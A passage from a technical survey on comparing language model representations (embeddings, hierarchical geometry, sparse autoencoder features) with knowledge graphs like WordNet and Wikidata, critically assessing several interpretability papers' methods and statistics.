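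Rules that define a relation such as IsA have a similar problem. "Is larger than" is also transitive and never holds in both directions between two different things, so a search based on those two properties could find size instead of subsumption. Hänni acknowledges the same problem in the search for preferences, where the expected value of any quantity would satisfy the proposed rules.

More rules wouldn't exclude a character whose beliefs are wrong but consistent. If Alice thinks that whales are fish and that all fish have gills, so whales have gills, her beliefs satisfy transitivity, inheritance and negation as well as the truth does. Hänni mentions the option of adding a few statements known to be true, such as "2+2=4". WordNet could supply one that Alice gets wrong, such as "a whale is a mammal", but the search would then depend on labels again.

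## Does the geometry of a model's vectors match the graph's hierarchy?

A language model's vectors loosely match the graph's hierarchy. Words that are close together in WordNet or Wikidata tend to have similar vectors, and broad categories stand out more clearly than narrow ones. Some of the neater patterns researchers have reported are weaker evidence of a match, because they also appear for invented categories or for vectors built only from word co-occurrence counts.

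### Lining a model up with Wikidata

One way to compare a graph with a model is to turn the graph into vectors too. A graph embedding gives each node a vector and adjusts the vectors until linked nodes fit together, for example by being close. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, took three ready-made embeddings of Wikidata, called BigGraph, TransE and ComplEx, and compared them with 21 models from the BERT, GPT, OPT and Pythia families. They:

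1. took 20,000 common English words that are also names of Wikidata entities
2. compressed each model's word vectors to the length of the graph's vectors, which is 200 or 512 numbers
3. used 16,000 of the words to find the rotation and scaling that best fits the model's vectors onto the graph's
4. applied the same rotation to the other 4,000 words and checked whether each one landed near its own entity.

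A rotation preserves the relative distances between words, so it can't create an arrangement that wasn't already there. In 512 dimensions it has only about 131,000 free parameters, and it is fitted to over 8 million coordinates from the training words. The linear maps in the last section, by contrast, had far too few examples to determine them.

The table shows how often the right entity was among the 50 nearest, in percent, for the largest model in each family. Chance is 1.25%.

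| Model | BigGraph | TransE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 23.9 | 50.8 | 39.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 20.3 | 52.9 | 44.4 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 27.6 | 65.1 | 47.8 |

Within a family, larger models usually matched Wikidata better. The match tended to improve with size in every comparison for OPT and Pythia, in about 90% for BERT and in about 80% for GPT. Size mattered much less across families. BERT-base, with about a sixtieth of Pythia-6.9B's parameters, matched Wikidata better than Pythia-6.9B on all three embeddings.

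Ambiguous words such as "bank" matched less well, probably because a single vector has to represent every meaning. In a separate comparison with TransE, ada-002 placed 81.3% of words with one meaning near the right entity, but 67.5% of words with four or more meanings.

Christiansen and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that these settle the debate over whether language models understand language. A word can be among the right 50 neighbours because the model has its topic right, and Wikidata's embeddings mix all kinds of links, so "is a kind of" and "is located in" both bring words closer together. A test of hierarchy has to distinguish the general concept from the specific one.

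### Hierarchy as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived what a hierarchy should look like from a definition of what a concept's vector should do. They studied the unembedding matrix, which a model uses to predict the next word. If g(y) is the vector for word y in that matrix, adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes the log-odds of "dog" over "hammer" by

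v · (g(dog) − g(hammer))

A vector for "animal" should make "dog" more likely relative to "hammer" but not relative to "cat", since dogs and cats are both animals. Its product with g(dog) must therefore equal its product with g(cat). In the ideal case, every animal word lies equally far along the animal direction. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words are at zero along that direction.

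The same reasoning applies one level down. Adding "animal" shouldn't favour mammals over other animals, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" must be at right angles to "animal":

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Suppose the vector for "animal" is (3, 0, 0), for "mammal" (3, 2, 0) and for "bird" (3, 0, 2). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 2, 0), and its dot product with the "animal" vector is zero. "Mammal" and "bird" share the "animal" component, (3, 0, 0), so they are fairly similar, with a cosine of 9/13, or about 0.69.

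Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a polytope, a shape whose corners are the members' vectors. Three members make a triangle and four make a tetrahedron. In theory, the triangle for mammal, bird and fish is at right angles to the vector for "animal".

To test this on Gemma 2B, they first whitened the word vectors, which means rescaling them so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

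g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ(y) is the original vector for the word y, γ̄ is the average vector over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The right angles disappeared without whitening.

The researchers took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they used 70% of the words to estimate a vector that keeps the category's words close together and separates them from other words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the remaining 30% also scored close to 0.

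The similarity between category vectors also followed WordNet's hierarchy. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" had similar vectors, as the theory predicts, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Results on Llama 3 8B were much the same.

Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a concept's vector would change the model's predictions. On average, the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a single pair, such as "lizard" and "dog", would often rise or fall by a factor of three.

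### How many right angles would appear anyway?

Random vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors of n numbers averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma's vectors of 2,048 numbers. A cosine near zero could therefore be due to chance, so Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero.

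This control doesn't settle whether the geometry matches the hierarchy. If c and r are unrelated vectors of the same length, r · (c − r) is about −‖r‖², so the cosine between r and c − r is about −0.71 whatever the vectors represent. A true parent gives a different result because its vector overlaps with the child's, but some overlap is guaranteed because every word in the "mammal" list is also in the "animal" list.

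An appendix to their paper shows that shared words alone can produce right angles. Suppose all the word vectors are at right angles to one another and have a squared length of d, and a category's vector is the average of its words. If the parent has N words, then

- parent · parent = d/N
- child · parent = d/N, as long as all the child's words are in the parent's list.

The step from the parent's vector to the child's has a dot product of zero with the parent's vector, so the two are at right angles. This holds even if the child is the set {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent is that set plus {France, scientist, diamond}.

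To rule this out, Park and colleagues sampled 70% of each category's words separately, so a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's. The cosines were still near zero for the real vectors, but about −0.2 for shuffled ones. The researchers conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

That conclusion also seems too strong. With unrelated word vectors, the formula above predicts a cosine of about −0.24 when the child makes up half of its parent's list, because two different samples have different averages. Real animal words resemble one another, so different samples give nearly the same average. The control is good evidence that WordNet's categories are coherent in Gemma, but it doesn't show that a hierarchy is needed to produce the right angles.

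Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, made the broader objection that whitening pushes almost everything towards right angles. They illustrate it with six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions, where whitening can make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant". If the vectors have length 1, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a, so

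blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the made-up hierarchy passes the test. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors, which gives −2, but its argument works with the average.) Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can be only approximately perpendicular.

They ran the original code on other categories and found the same patterns for:

- joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions
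- five categories of about 100 random objects each
- animal words in an unembedding matrix with random, untrained values.

The polytopes are even weaker evidence. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so the vectors for four random lists of words will form one too.

Golechha and colleagues argue that the right angles and polytopes are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimensions, and they are largely right. But their objection doesn't explain why left-out animal words fall on the animal side, or why "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, since both results disappeared when the vectors were shuffled. Those two results are better evidence that Gemma's vectors follow WordNet.

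### A simpler explanation: which words occur together

Even a real match with WordNet need not mean that the model has a special way of storing hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to the fact that "tree" appears near "plant" in text more often than near "organism". They measured co-occurrence with

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

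where P_ij is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each appears at all. M is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts. On average, M fell steeply with distance in WordNet. For organisms it fitted the curve 1.967 e^(−1.235 d), where d is the number of links between two words, so each extra link cuts it by about 70%.

Word2vec's vectors depend on these co-occurrences. Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on distance in a regular tree and falls as that distance grows, the main directions of variation separate the tree's broad branches first, then the narrower ones. One such tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. In one direction, all seven words have the same sign. The strongest of the other directions separates plants from animals, and the next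 two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. On the fitted curve, the split between plants and animals accounts for about 1.5 times as much variation as each of the narrower splits.

The prediction held for word2vec and Gemma 2B. In both, the main directions matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling, across many sets of 15 words arranged as trees in WordNet. Nava and Wyart then applied the right-angle test to vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone, without any language model. The angles were close to 90 degrees, though not exactly.

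Nava and Wyart make a different claim from Golechha and colleagues: the match with WordNet is real, but it comes from the statistics of text. They add that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it is the only cause in Gemma, which learns from far more than pairs of words. They also left out ambiguous words, where a model's use of context should matter most.

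For someone using WordNet as an answer key, geometry alone is weak evidence of a concept, because a table of word counts would pass many of the same tests.

### The hierarchy in the middle layers

The unembedding matrix holds one fixed vector per token, so it can't show how a model represents "Babe Ruth", which takes several tokens, or what happens in earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* addresses both limits by applying the inverted linear maps from the last section to whole hierarchies, such as the one that runs from Tokyo to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. The data on people and organisations came from Wikidata, the data on organisms from Park and colleagues' WordNet data, and the data on places and research topics from other databases.

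The researchers tested the maps on whole branches that they hadn't used to build them. For places, they built the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified a child's parent with 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for an ordinary linear classifier. Across the four models, accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.8% when the researchers shuffled the parents within each level, so the maps captured more than the difference between specific and general words.

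The researchers also tested whether models represent "is a kind of" or "is part of" the same way across all subjects and levels of the hierarchy. A single map still found the right parent 66% of the time. But when they used it to change a child's parent, the new parent became more likely than the old one in only 36% of cases, compared with 56% when they used a separate map for each subject and level. The directions that affect predictions about places seem to differ largely from those for people or animals.

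An edit to a place's country could also change its region and continent. After the researchers moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. Across edits of this kind, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should change no more often than the country. The edit may instead push the place towards a broad part of the world rather than a particular country.

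### Concepts as regions

The closest geometric picture of subsumption is a small region, such as "dog", inside a larger one, such as "animal". One vector per concept can't show this containment directly.

An early attempt to find such regions was a bachelor's thesis by Bricman, in *Nested State Clouds*. Bricman took 100 hand-picked concepts, dropped any with fewer than 768 occurrences in a collection of books, and saved BERT's last-layer vector for each occurrence. The vectors for "fruit" form a cloud, which should surround the cloud for "apple", because people use "fruit" to refer to apples and other fruits. A matrix called a conceptor summarises each cloud as an ellipsoid:

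C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

where R records how the cloud's vectors vary together, I is the identity matrix, and α sets how closely C follows the cloud. One ellipsoid contains another if all the eigenvalues of C₁ − C₂ are positive, meaning that the first is wider in every direction. Real clouds never pass such a strict test, so Bricman used the average of the eigenvalues. A search program then picked a sparse set of links with high scores.

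In small examples it found sensible links, such as "fruit" above "apple", but no test on the scale of WordNet followed. Averaging the eigenvalues also removes most of the geometry. The average eigenvalue of C₁ − C₂ equals the average for C₁ minus the average for C₂, so the result compares only the ellipsoids' sizes, not their positions. A large cloud for "galaxy" would count as more general than a small one for "apple".

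This also explains an error Bricman noticed, in which the program linked "food" directly to "potato" and skipped "vegetable". With a score of this kind, the gap from "food" to "potato" is the sum of the gaps from "food" to "vegetable" and from "vegetable" to "potato", so the direct link always scores higher than either of the shorter ones. Ambiguous words were also a problem. For example, the cloud for "plant" contained separate clusters for vegetation, factories and the act of planting.

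### Concepts defined by their attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines the regions by attributes instead of by clouds. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that builds concepts from a table of objects and attributes, such as this one:

| | Flies | Hunts | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Yes | No | No |
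| Eagle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wolf | No | Yes | No |
| Pike | No | Yes | Yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The objects are all those that have all of the attributes, and the attributes are all those that the objects share. For example, {dove, eagle} with {flies} is a formal concept, but {dove} with {flies} is not, because eagles fly too.

One concept falls under another if its objects are a subset of the other's. {Eagle} with {flies, hunts} therefore falls under {dove, eagle} with {flies}. Any two concepts also have:

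- a meet, the most general concept that falls under both. The meet of the fliers and the hunters is {eagle}, with the attributes of both groups.
- a join, the most specific concept that covers both. The join of {eagle} and {pike} is {eagle, wolf, pike}, with the one attribute they share, hunting.

An ordering in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice.

Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m in the model's space. An object with vector v has the attribute if

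v · d_m ≥ τ_m

The boundary divides the space into two half-spaces. The region for "flies and hunts" is where two half-spaces overlap. Adding an attribute can shrink a region but never enlarge it, so a concept that has all of another's attributes plus more lies inside the other's region.

Xiong proves that directions and thresholds of this kind always produce a lattice. But the proof works for any directions, including random ones, because every table of yes-or-no answers produces a lattice. The hypothesis is therefore informative about language models only if the model's vectors give the right table.

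#### Testing the lattice on WordNet

The test used five parts of WordNet: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. Each part contains 1,009 to 7,704 objects and 60 to 184 attributes. Xiong averaged each object's last-layer hidden states over its tokens and synonyms, then used a linear method to find the direction that best separates objects with each attribute from those without it.

For subsumption, the method first gives each concept a profile π, which lists how far the concept lies along each attribute direction. The degree to which A falls under B is then

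Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), with φ(x) = ln(1 + e^x)

Both sums run over the attributes. The score measures how strongly A has each attribute, giving more weight to those that are strong in B. Suppose the values for flying and hunting are (0.6, 0.8) for an eagle and (0.8, −0.6) for a bird. The score is 0.66 for "an eagle is a bird" and 0.51 for "a bird is an eagle", so the method gets the direction right.

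The table gives F1 scores in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The subsumption baseline uses averages of the vectors instead of directions chosen to separate objects.

| Part of WordNet | Attributes | Subsumption | Subsumption, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

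Gemma 7B had the highest attribute score, 83.2 on animals and plants, and Llama had the highest subsumption score, 77.1. Scores were lower for events and cognition, where larger versions of Llama improved the most.

The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which chose the attributes and decided which objects have them. WordNet doesn't list what animals eat or where they live. A score of 82.5 shows that a linear method can recover GPT-4o's answers from Llama's hidden states. Both models learned from large amounts of text, so they could share mistakes. Only the subsumption scores use WordNet as the answer key, and they still rely on directions that Xiong fitted to GPT-4o's labels.

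The inclusion score is also less sensitive than the example suggests. Xiong scales each profile to a length of 1, so with 100 attributes a typical entry is only about 0.1 or −0.1. If half the entries are positive and half are negative, a concept's inclusion in itself is 0.502, barely above the 0.5 for a profile of zeros. When entries are this small, the score depends mostly on whether A's entries tend to be positive, and only slightly on how well they match B's. The method may be measuring how specific a concept is more than which broader concepts it falls under. Shuffling the parents within each level, as the study of the middle layers did, would help test this.

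#### Why the meet of a dog and a wolf is a terrier

By definition, the meet of two concepts has the attributes of both. Xiong calculates the meet of two profiles by taking the smaller value for each attribute, and the join by taking the larger. This looks backwards. With the attributes in the order of the table of animals, the fliers are (1, 0, 0) and the hunters are (0, 1, 0). Their meet should be flying and hunting, and the larger values give this profile, (1, 1, 0). The smaller values give (0, 0, 0), which describes everything in the table. Taking the smaller value is the usual rule for deciding whether an object belongs to two groups at once, but the profiles list attributes, and a narrower group has more of them.

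The examples are mixed too:

| Pair | Some of the top results for the join | Some of the top results for the meet |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | predator, animal, canine, pet | dog, hound, puppy, terrier, beagle |
| Horse and zebra | equid, hoofed, ungulate, stallion | horse, pony, stallion, mare |
| Carrot and parsnip | root, vegetable, crunchy, garden | carrot, parsnip, radish, beet |

The joins include correct general terms such as "canine" and "equid", but also "pet", which doesn't cover wolves, and "stallion", which doesn't cover zebras. The meets are mostly wrong. A terrier isn't a wolf, and a radish is neither a carrot nor a parsnip. These lists look more like groups of similar things, which a search for nearby vectors would also produce, than refined intersections of the two categories, which is how Xiong reads them.

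In a larger test, Xiong sampled 200 pairs from each part of WordNet and checked how high the correct meet and join ranked. The method beat both random ranking and a search near the average of the two vectors. But each pair had to share a descendant, and WordNet has few such pairs in which neither concept falls under the other. Its 7,342 animal concepts have 7,473 hypernym links, only 132 more than a tree of that size would need, so few of these concepts have two parents. Unless the sample excluded pairs in which one concept falls under the other, most must have been like "dog" and "mammal", where the correct meet is just "dog" and the correct join is "mammal".

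Independent attributes would make the hypothesis easier to test. The properties that people listed in Derby and colleagues' study could fill the table without another language model. ConceptNet's HasProperty and CapableOf links could fill a larger one, though someone would have to check the empty cells, because a missing link doesn't mean the concept lacks the attribute.

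## Can a graph name the features a model learned without labels?

A knowledge graph can name only the features that match something its builders listed, and investigators can use it to measure how good each match is. Researchers have tried this more on image networks than on language models, and some of the most striking matches are based on very few examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of features but identifies them only by number. The usual remedy is to show a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a label. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for 129,642 of the 131,072 features in one SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

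These labels are easy to produce but hard to check. If a feature's strongest examples all mention beagles, a language model may label it "beagles" even though it responds to every dog. The labels are also free text, so nothing connects a feature called "dogs" to one called "animals", whereas a name from WordNet comes with its place in a hierarchy.

### Matching one feature to a concept

Suppose an investigator wants a WordNet name for an SAE feature. They:

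1. collect text in which annotators have marked the WordNet sense of each noun
2. run the model and record which nouns activate the feature
3. find, for each WordNet concept, all the nouns that refer to it or to one of its hyponyms
4. calculate precision and recall for each concept
5. choose the concept with the best combined score and test it on new text.

Precision is the share of nouns activating the feature that fall under the concept. Recall is the share of nouns under the concept that activate the feature.

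A hypothetical feature is active on 180 nouns, of which 150 refer to dogs, 20 to wolves and foxes, and 10 to other things, such as leashes.

| Concept | Nouns in the text | Nouns that activate the feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 15 | 15 | 8% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Dog | 200 | 150 | 83% | 75% | 0.79 |
| Canine | 240 | 170 | 94% | 71% | 0.81 |
| Animal | 1,000 | 170 | 94% | 17% | 0.29 |

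"Canine" scores highest, but by so little that new text could reverse the order. The result also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

WordNet has tens of thousands of noun concepts, so a feature may match one of them fairly well by chance. Testing the match on new text guards against this, and so does running the same search on random features.

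### Comparing sets of features with a graph

*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) compares whole sets of features with an ontology, a formal description of the classes in a subject area and how they relate. It uses 16 ontologies about academic conferences, written in OWL, a standard language based on description logic. An answer key lists 174 pairs of classes that mean the same thing but come from different ontologies, such as two classes called "Author".

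The researchers wrote a short and a long English description of each class and machine-translated both into French and Chinese. They ran the descriptions through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which SAE features were active at each layer. To combine two languages, they kept only the features that both versions activated and averaged their strengths. The table shows how strongly the similarity between two classes' features correlated with the answer key, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

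| Description | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Combining languages helped, although adding French made almost no difference for the long descriptions. O'Reilly and colleagues infer that combining languages removes features tied to one language and leaves purer concepts.

The study's own example makes that hard to accept. For one "Author" class, the English description activated 11 features and the Chinese one 8, with 3 in common. The automatic labels for those three refer to the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". Either the labels are wrong or the features have little to do with authors. Some of the matched classes also share a name, and the study doesn't test how well simply comparing the words would work.

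Yang and colleagues made that comparison. Their method takes an entry in one graph and ranks the entries in another by how similar their SAE features are. First it reduces the influence of common features by giving each feature f the weight

weight(f) = max(0, log(N / (1 + n_f)))

where N is the number of entries and n_f is the number that activate the feature. In a set of 1,000 entries, a feature active on 999 of them gets a weight of 0, and one active on 9 gets 4.6. This matters because one feature, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens in a large collection of text.

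The table shows results for matching 304 YAGO entries with Wikidata. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct entry, so a perfect method scores 1.

| What the method compares | Score |
|---|---|
| The words themselves | 0.899 |
| Gemma 2 9B's hidden states | 0.860 |
| SAE features without weights | 0.872 |
| Random features with weights | 0.797 |
| SAE features with weights | 0.962 |

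Without weights, SAE features did worse than the words themselves, but with weights they did best. Random features scored low, so the weights alone don't explain the improvement.

The similarity between two entries is a sum with one term per feature, so an investigator can see which features produced a match. When the method matched "trainstation" in one graph with "RailwayStation" in another, two features for railroads and stations contributed 93% of the similarity. If a feature contributes heavily to many matches between station entries, "station" would be a reasonable name for it. But a feature can also produce wrong matches. For example, the method incorrectly matched "has first name" with "has name" because both depended most on a feature labelled "variable names in programming code".

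### Defining a feature by several properties

Many features may not fit a single concept. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability*, which d'Aquin and Klochko presented at a workshop in November 2025, describes a method that defines each unit (a neuron or an SAE feature) by several properties in a graph. The method takes the 20 inputs that activate the unit most and the 20 that activate it least, looks up each one in the graph, and collects properties up to two links away. It then trains a decision tree, a short series of questions about those properties, to tell the two groups apart. The tree serves as the unit's definition, and its accuracy measures how well the definition fits.

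They tried this on a model that predicted from painters' DBpedia biographies whether a major museum had exhibited their work. For one unit, the tree split first on whether the painter belonged to the socialist realism movement, then on era and Romania, and was 92.5% accurate. The tree for another unit mainly separated Italian painters from Spanish ones and was 95% accurate. Both units came from a clustering method called a self-organizing map, not from an SAE.

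These figures are less impressive than they look because there are only 40 inputs per unit. If a graph contained 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no properties, each true of a random half of the inputs, the best of them would still separate the two groups with about 75% accuracy, and a tree that combines several properties could do better. D'Aquin and Klochko don't describe testing the trees on separate inputs.

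They did test SAE features in a network that predicts a material's formation energy. Trees with a single question averaged 78% to 84% accuracy, depending on the layer, compared with 74% to 81% for the network's own neurons. But these averages cover only the best 16 units in each layer, and the SAE's best 16 came from a pool three times as large.

The method also replaces missing values with zero, which breaks the open-world assumption. A painter whose movement nobody recorded is treated the same as one who belonged to no movement.

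#### Concept induction

Concept induction looks for a formula in description logic instead of a tree. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, applied it to neurons in an image network. The search starts with three things:

- P, a set of inputs that activate the neuron
- N, a set of inputs that don't
- K, a graph that describes the inputs and the classes they belong to.

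The ideal result is a formula E that follows from K for every input in P and for none in N. Usually no formula fits perfectly, so the program ranks the candidates by

coverage(E) = (inputs in P where E follows + inputs in N where it doesn't) / (all inputs)

Suppose a neuron responds to pictures of bedrooms. One candidate is

∃contains.Bed ⊓ ∃contains.Lamp

where ⊓ means "and", so the formula covers pictures that contain both a bed and a lamp. If it holds for 45 of 50 pictures in P and 10 of 50 in N, its coverage is (45 + 40)/100, or 85%.

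Missing facts can raise or lower this score. A lamp that nobody recorded can lower coverage if the picture is in P and raise it if the picture is in N.

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used the method to name the 64 neurons in one layer of a network that recognises scenes such as kitchens and streets. Their graph was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. People had already listed the objects in each picture, and a program linked each object to the class with exactly the same name. The researchers report that the neurons' names compared well with those from GPT-4 and from a method that uses a model trained on images and text.

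In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) built a graph from measurements of farm images, such as texture and edges. They tested 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a measurement on images they had not used to find the pairings, and only 27.4% held up. The rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. Deep layers tend to respond to whole objects, so a graph that lists only textures may lack the right terms for them.

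For a language model, the inputs would be sentences instead of pictures. Someone would first have to link the words in each sentence to the correct senses in the graph, because a program that matches names exactly would confuse a river bank with a financial bank.

### When one feature absorbs another

Feature absorption, in which a general feature stays silent when a more specific one is active, happens because training rewards an SAE for using few features. Suppose a hidden state for "dog" is the sum of an animal direction and a dog direction:

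h = d_animal + d_dog

The SAE can rebuild h with two features, one for each direction, or it can store the whole sum in its "dog" feature and use only that one. Both rebuild h perfectly, but the second has a lower training loss because it uses fewer features. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate on dogs, though it still activates on cats and horses.

Absorption distorts the matching described earlier. If a text mentions 1,000 animals, 200 of them dogs, an "animal" feature that misses every dog has a recall of 80% at best. Concept induction could describe the feature exactly as Animal ⊓ ¬Dog, if the program allows negation. Formulas with exceptions like this would be a useful warning that absorption has occurred.

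*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features. In the table, the parent is the more general feature and its children are the more specific ones.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature stands for something people can understand |
| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
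| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent have something in common |
| Activation implication | When a child is active, so is its parent |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as active as the child |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child |
| Conditional correlation | Parent and child activations get stronger together |

The familiar, hard form of absorption breaks the fourth requirement. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. The soft form breaks the last requirement, and a test that checks only whether a feature is on or off would miss it.

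They trained six kinds of SAE on images that three existing models had processed. For all but one kind, they built the hierarchy afterwards by placing one feature above another if the first was usually active whenever the second was. This rule favours pairs that satisfy activation implication. A pair with severe hard absorption gets no link, so the scores understate how common the problem is.

In tests using images and the CLIP model, about a third of a standard SAE's features fitted into a hierarchy. Child features were mostly more specific than their parents, but their activation strengths were inconsistent. Most hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was an SAE trained to rebuild its input at several degrees of sparsity, which had 1,147 features at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for the standard SAE. Another SAE had a hierarchy built into its design, but it still showed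 soft absorption, and its child features were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

A hierarchy can score well on these measures and still group the wrong things together. In one example, swimming pools and billiard tables were grouped under a shared feature for "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions as well as images. WordNet would expose this mistake because it separates the senses of a word, but ConceptNet could make the feature look correct.

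These results come only from images, but WordNet could also be used to test language models directly. An investigator could find features that match "dog" and "animal", then count how often the "animal" feature is active when the "dog" feature is. If the "animal" feature responded to most other animals but not to dogs, absorption would be a likely explanation.

### Concepts that nobody listed

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that a graph might lack. They grouped BERT's hidden states for about 210,000 words in news sentences into 1,000 clusters, and only then examined what the words in each cluster had in common.

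Just 3.9% of the clusters in the last layer matched a WordNet category, meaning that at least 90% of the cluster's words belonged to that category. Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained those used for amounts of money. A third grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", even when nothing in the sentence indicated that the person was a woman. That cluster is a good reason to look beyond the graph, because an investigator checking BERT for bias would want to know about it and probably wouldn't find it under any WordNet category.

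The gap between 3.9% and 87% exaggerates what graphs miss, though. Some clusters reflected grammar or spelling, which WordNet doesn't try to cover. Others contained names, such as places in Germany, that Wikidata could identify. WordNet also matched more clusters in BERT's early layers than in its last one. People are good at finding something in common among almost any set of words. Mixing in random groups would have shown how often annotators call a meaningless cluster meaningful.

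D'Aquin and Klochko point out that when no property in the graph explains a feature, the graph may be incomplete, or the method that extracted the feature may have failed. A practical approach would be to name features with the graph first, then have people examine the ones left unnamed. If several people independently described a feature the same way, and that description predicted the feature's activations on new text, the investigator could add the concept to the graph.

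#### Does a model have an ontology at all?

In AI alignment, "ontology" usually means the set of categories a mind uses to think about the world. Some researchers hope to find a network's ontology and translate human concepts and values into it. Others doubt that there is one to find. The usual picture, they argue, treats thinking as two steps:

F(x) = R(O(x))

O turns an input x into concepts, and R reasons about them to produce an output. The sceptics say this picture comes from how thinking feels to people, and that there is little evidence it fits neural networks. A network may keep filtering and combining information through all its layers, with no point where concepts end and reasoning begins. Or there may be many places to divide the network, each giving a different set of concepts.

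Defenders reply that the two-step picture is a simplified model, which can be useful if people remember what it leaves out. Some say an ontology is mainly about how a system divides up its model of the world. Others use a much looser definition, under which any system that tells things apart has an ontology, even a sensor that responds to bright light. Still others reply that the idea concerns powerful future systems and needn't describe every network today.

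Naming features doesn't require the two-step picture, because a feature can respond reliably to dogs whether or not a separate part of the network reasons about them. The sceptics' point about many possible dividing lines is a bigger problem, because a graph might match the features in one layer well and those in another badly, as Dalvi and colleagues saw in BERT. An investigator should therefore report a separate match for each layer and shouldn't call any one layer's match the model's ontology.

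### Building a graph from the features

Another approach is to build a new graph whose nodes are the features. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this with Gemma 2 and a biology textbook. They first removed features for punctuation, formatting and other general patterns by comparing activations on the biology book with those on a history and a geology textbook. An automated reviewer then checked whether each remaining feature stood for a biology concept visible in the text.

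One version of the graph links features that are active in the same sentences. The strength of a link is

J = (sentences with both) / (sentences with either)

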